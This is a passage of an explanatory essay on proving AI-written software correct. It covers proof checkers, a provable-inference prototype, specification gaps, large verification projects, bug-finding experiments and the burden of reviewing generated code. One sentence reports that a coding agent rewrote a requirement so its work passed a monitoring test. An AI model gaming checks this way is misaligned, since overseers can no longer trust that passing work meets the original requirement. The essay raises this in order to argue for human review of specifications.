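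Leip describes an attempt by two security companies to prove properties of programs for x86, the processor type in most PCs. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 316 instructions in the x86 version, compared with 14 in the RISC-V version. Their proof covers a complete run of a small program, but it assumes a particular processor model and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The proved statement also allows the program to crash while starting up, before it reaches its main task, which would surprise anyone who had heard only that the program was proved correct.

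The checker is the easiest of these to trust because it is small and thousands of proofs can rely on the same one. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean, another language for checked proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two independent checkers accepted the proof, and both have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. But the mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understood the argument yet.

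People can also check software without understanding it. An auditor can have excellent grounds for believing that an image decoder won't crash, even if they can't follow the proof or the decoder's code. A proof can therefore make a system more auditable without making it more interpretable, as the introduction uses those terms.

Cryptographers have used related methods on trained networks. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside researchers, can prove that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Without such a proof, a customer can't tell whether a company has switched to a cheaper model, and a regulator can't tell whether the model it tested is the one the public uses. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17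 seconds, but producing proofs made the model about 72 times slower per graphics processor. The proof establishes which weights produced the reply but doesn't explain why.

FlashProve also warns that its research paper, formal description and running code may not match. Someone has to read the formal statements by hand to check whether they do.

### A proof of the wrong thing

The lender's specification above has a serious gap. It requires the program to refuse everyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, so this program satisfies it:

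```
FOR every applicant
THEN refuse
```

A proof checker would accept a proof that the program meets the specification. To exclude this program, the bank has to add a requirement that everyone at or below 40% gets a loan. The guarantee for the 123 libraries has the same weakness, because an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that any AI-written proof, even once checked, applies only to its specification and its description of the program, so the difficult work has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which benefits if customers think they still need experts. But Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion after a much larger project.

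DeepMind's team used agents running Gemini 4 to verify the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the encryption and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program followed it. The team spent most of its effort on specifications and wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review, which is about 65,000 lines if "codebase" means the Lean code.

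The proof shows that the library encrypts messages as specified, but not whether somebody has altered the rest of the app to copy messages before encrypting them. Similarly, an engineer could have proved that Robodebt's software correctly divided a year's income by 26, but the debts would still have been unlawful.

This is why it matters more who reads the specification than who reads the proof. The lending rule is short enough for a compliance officer to check against the bank's policy, but a specification for encryption needs a cryptographer to check it. People should also approve any change a model makes to a specification, because an agent that can rewrite a requirement can make its work pass without meeting the original one, as OpenAI's coding agent did with the monitoring test.

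Even good specifications can't cover uses that nobody foresaw. In *Cyber Defence*, New York Times reporter Metz notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

### The value of a stated rule

Written requirements help reviewers even when nobody attempts a full proof. Anthropic tested this with 21 known logic bugs, which are faults that break a rule the program should follow. In the loan program, one such rule might be that every application gets exactly one decision. Claude Mythos 5 searched the original code with several methods, first without being told the rule and then with it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (2026) gives the results:

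| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to prove the code correct in ordinary language | 8 | 21 |
| Generating test inputs (fuzzing) | 0 | 1 |
| Tracing possible routes through the code with a separate program | 0 | 2 |

In this experiment, code review succeeded nearly twice as often when the reviewer knew the rule that the bug broke. A company that keeps a clear record of what its software should do can therefore have that software checked much more thoroughly, whoever wrote the code. But a reviewer looking for unknown bugs would have a long list of possible rules and no hint about which to check first.

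The models may also have memorised some of the bugs from their training data. When Anthropic asked about the bugs without showing the code, its recent models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed through 2024. The nine of the 21 bugs that no model recognised are a fairer test. Without the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 found one of these nine and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found five.

### More code than people can review

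Models can write readable code faster than people can review it. If an agent writes 10,000 lines in a day and a reviewer can properly check 400 lines an hour, one day's output takes 25 hours to review. A company could hire more reviewers, review less carefully or let another model do some of the reviewing. Many companies will probably choose the last option. They would then depend on a trained network again, but only to check the code, not to make each decision.

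Two METR studies measured how much work review involves. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They used AI tools on about half the tasks, chosen at random, and took 19% longer on those. They accepted less than 44% of the code the tools produced and spent part of their time checking and cleaning it up.

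*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked open-source maintainers to judge changes written by AI agents. All the changes had passed automated tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

The models in both studies are old, and current ones would almost certainly do better. The second study is still useful because it distinguishes code that passes tests from code that is good enough to keep. Voyager's `mineFiveCoalOresV2`, for example, would have passed a test that counted five pieces of coal.

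Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that a formal proof can rule out whole classes of bugs in large parts of a program, which leaves reviewers free to concentrate on the rest. This division of labour is reasonable as long as the company says clearly which parts have proofs. Otherwise, a customer may assume that a "verified" product has no unverified code.

Proofs also need maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code hadn't changed, but the latest version of the proving software couldn't complete the proof. Ochem knew how to repair it but expected the work to take several days, and he kept putting it off until he could give the job to an AI agent. AI-generated proofs may therefore help more with maintenance than with the first version, since a company can ask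 for a new proof every time the code or the tools change.

### Tasks that nobody can write out

Voyager had no vision and did not need to recognise objects, because its programs controlled the character through an interface that supplied the names and positions of nearby blocks. GPT-4 therefore received "coal ore" as text. With only a screenshot, a program written by the model would have needed some way to find the coal in the image.

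The bank would have the same difficulty with payslips. A model could easily write the lending rules, and it could write code to read a form with a fixed layout. But to read the income from a crooked photograph of an unfamiliar payslip, a sensible program would probably call a trained network, so the bank would again have the hybrid system described earlier.

A model that wrote every step itself might produce thousands of lines about edges, shadows and the shapes of digits. An engineer could read every line and still not know when the program would mistake a 3 for an 8. Proof wouldn't solve this, because the specification would have to define which arrangements of pixels count as a 3, including badly printed ones. Claude could prove that a decoder opens any image file under 64 MB without crashing, because "without crashing" has an exact definition, but nobody has written an equally exact definition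 of what a picture shows.
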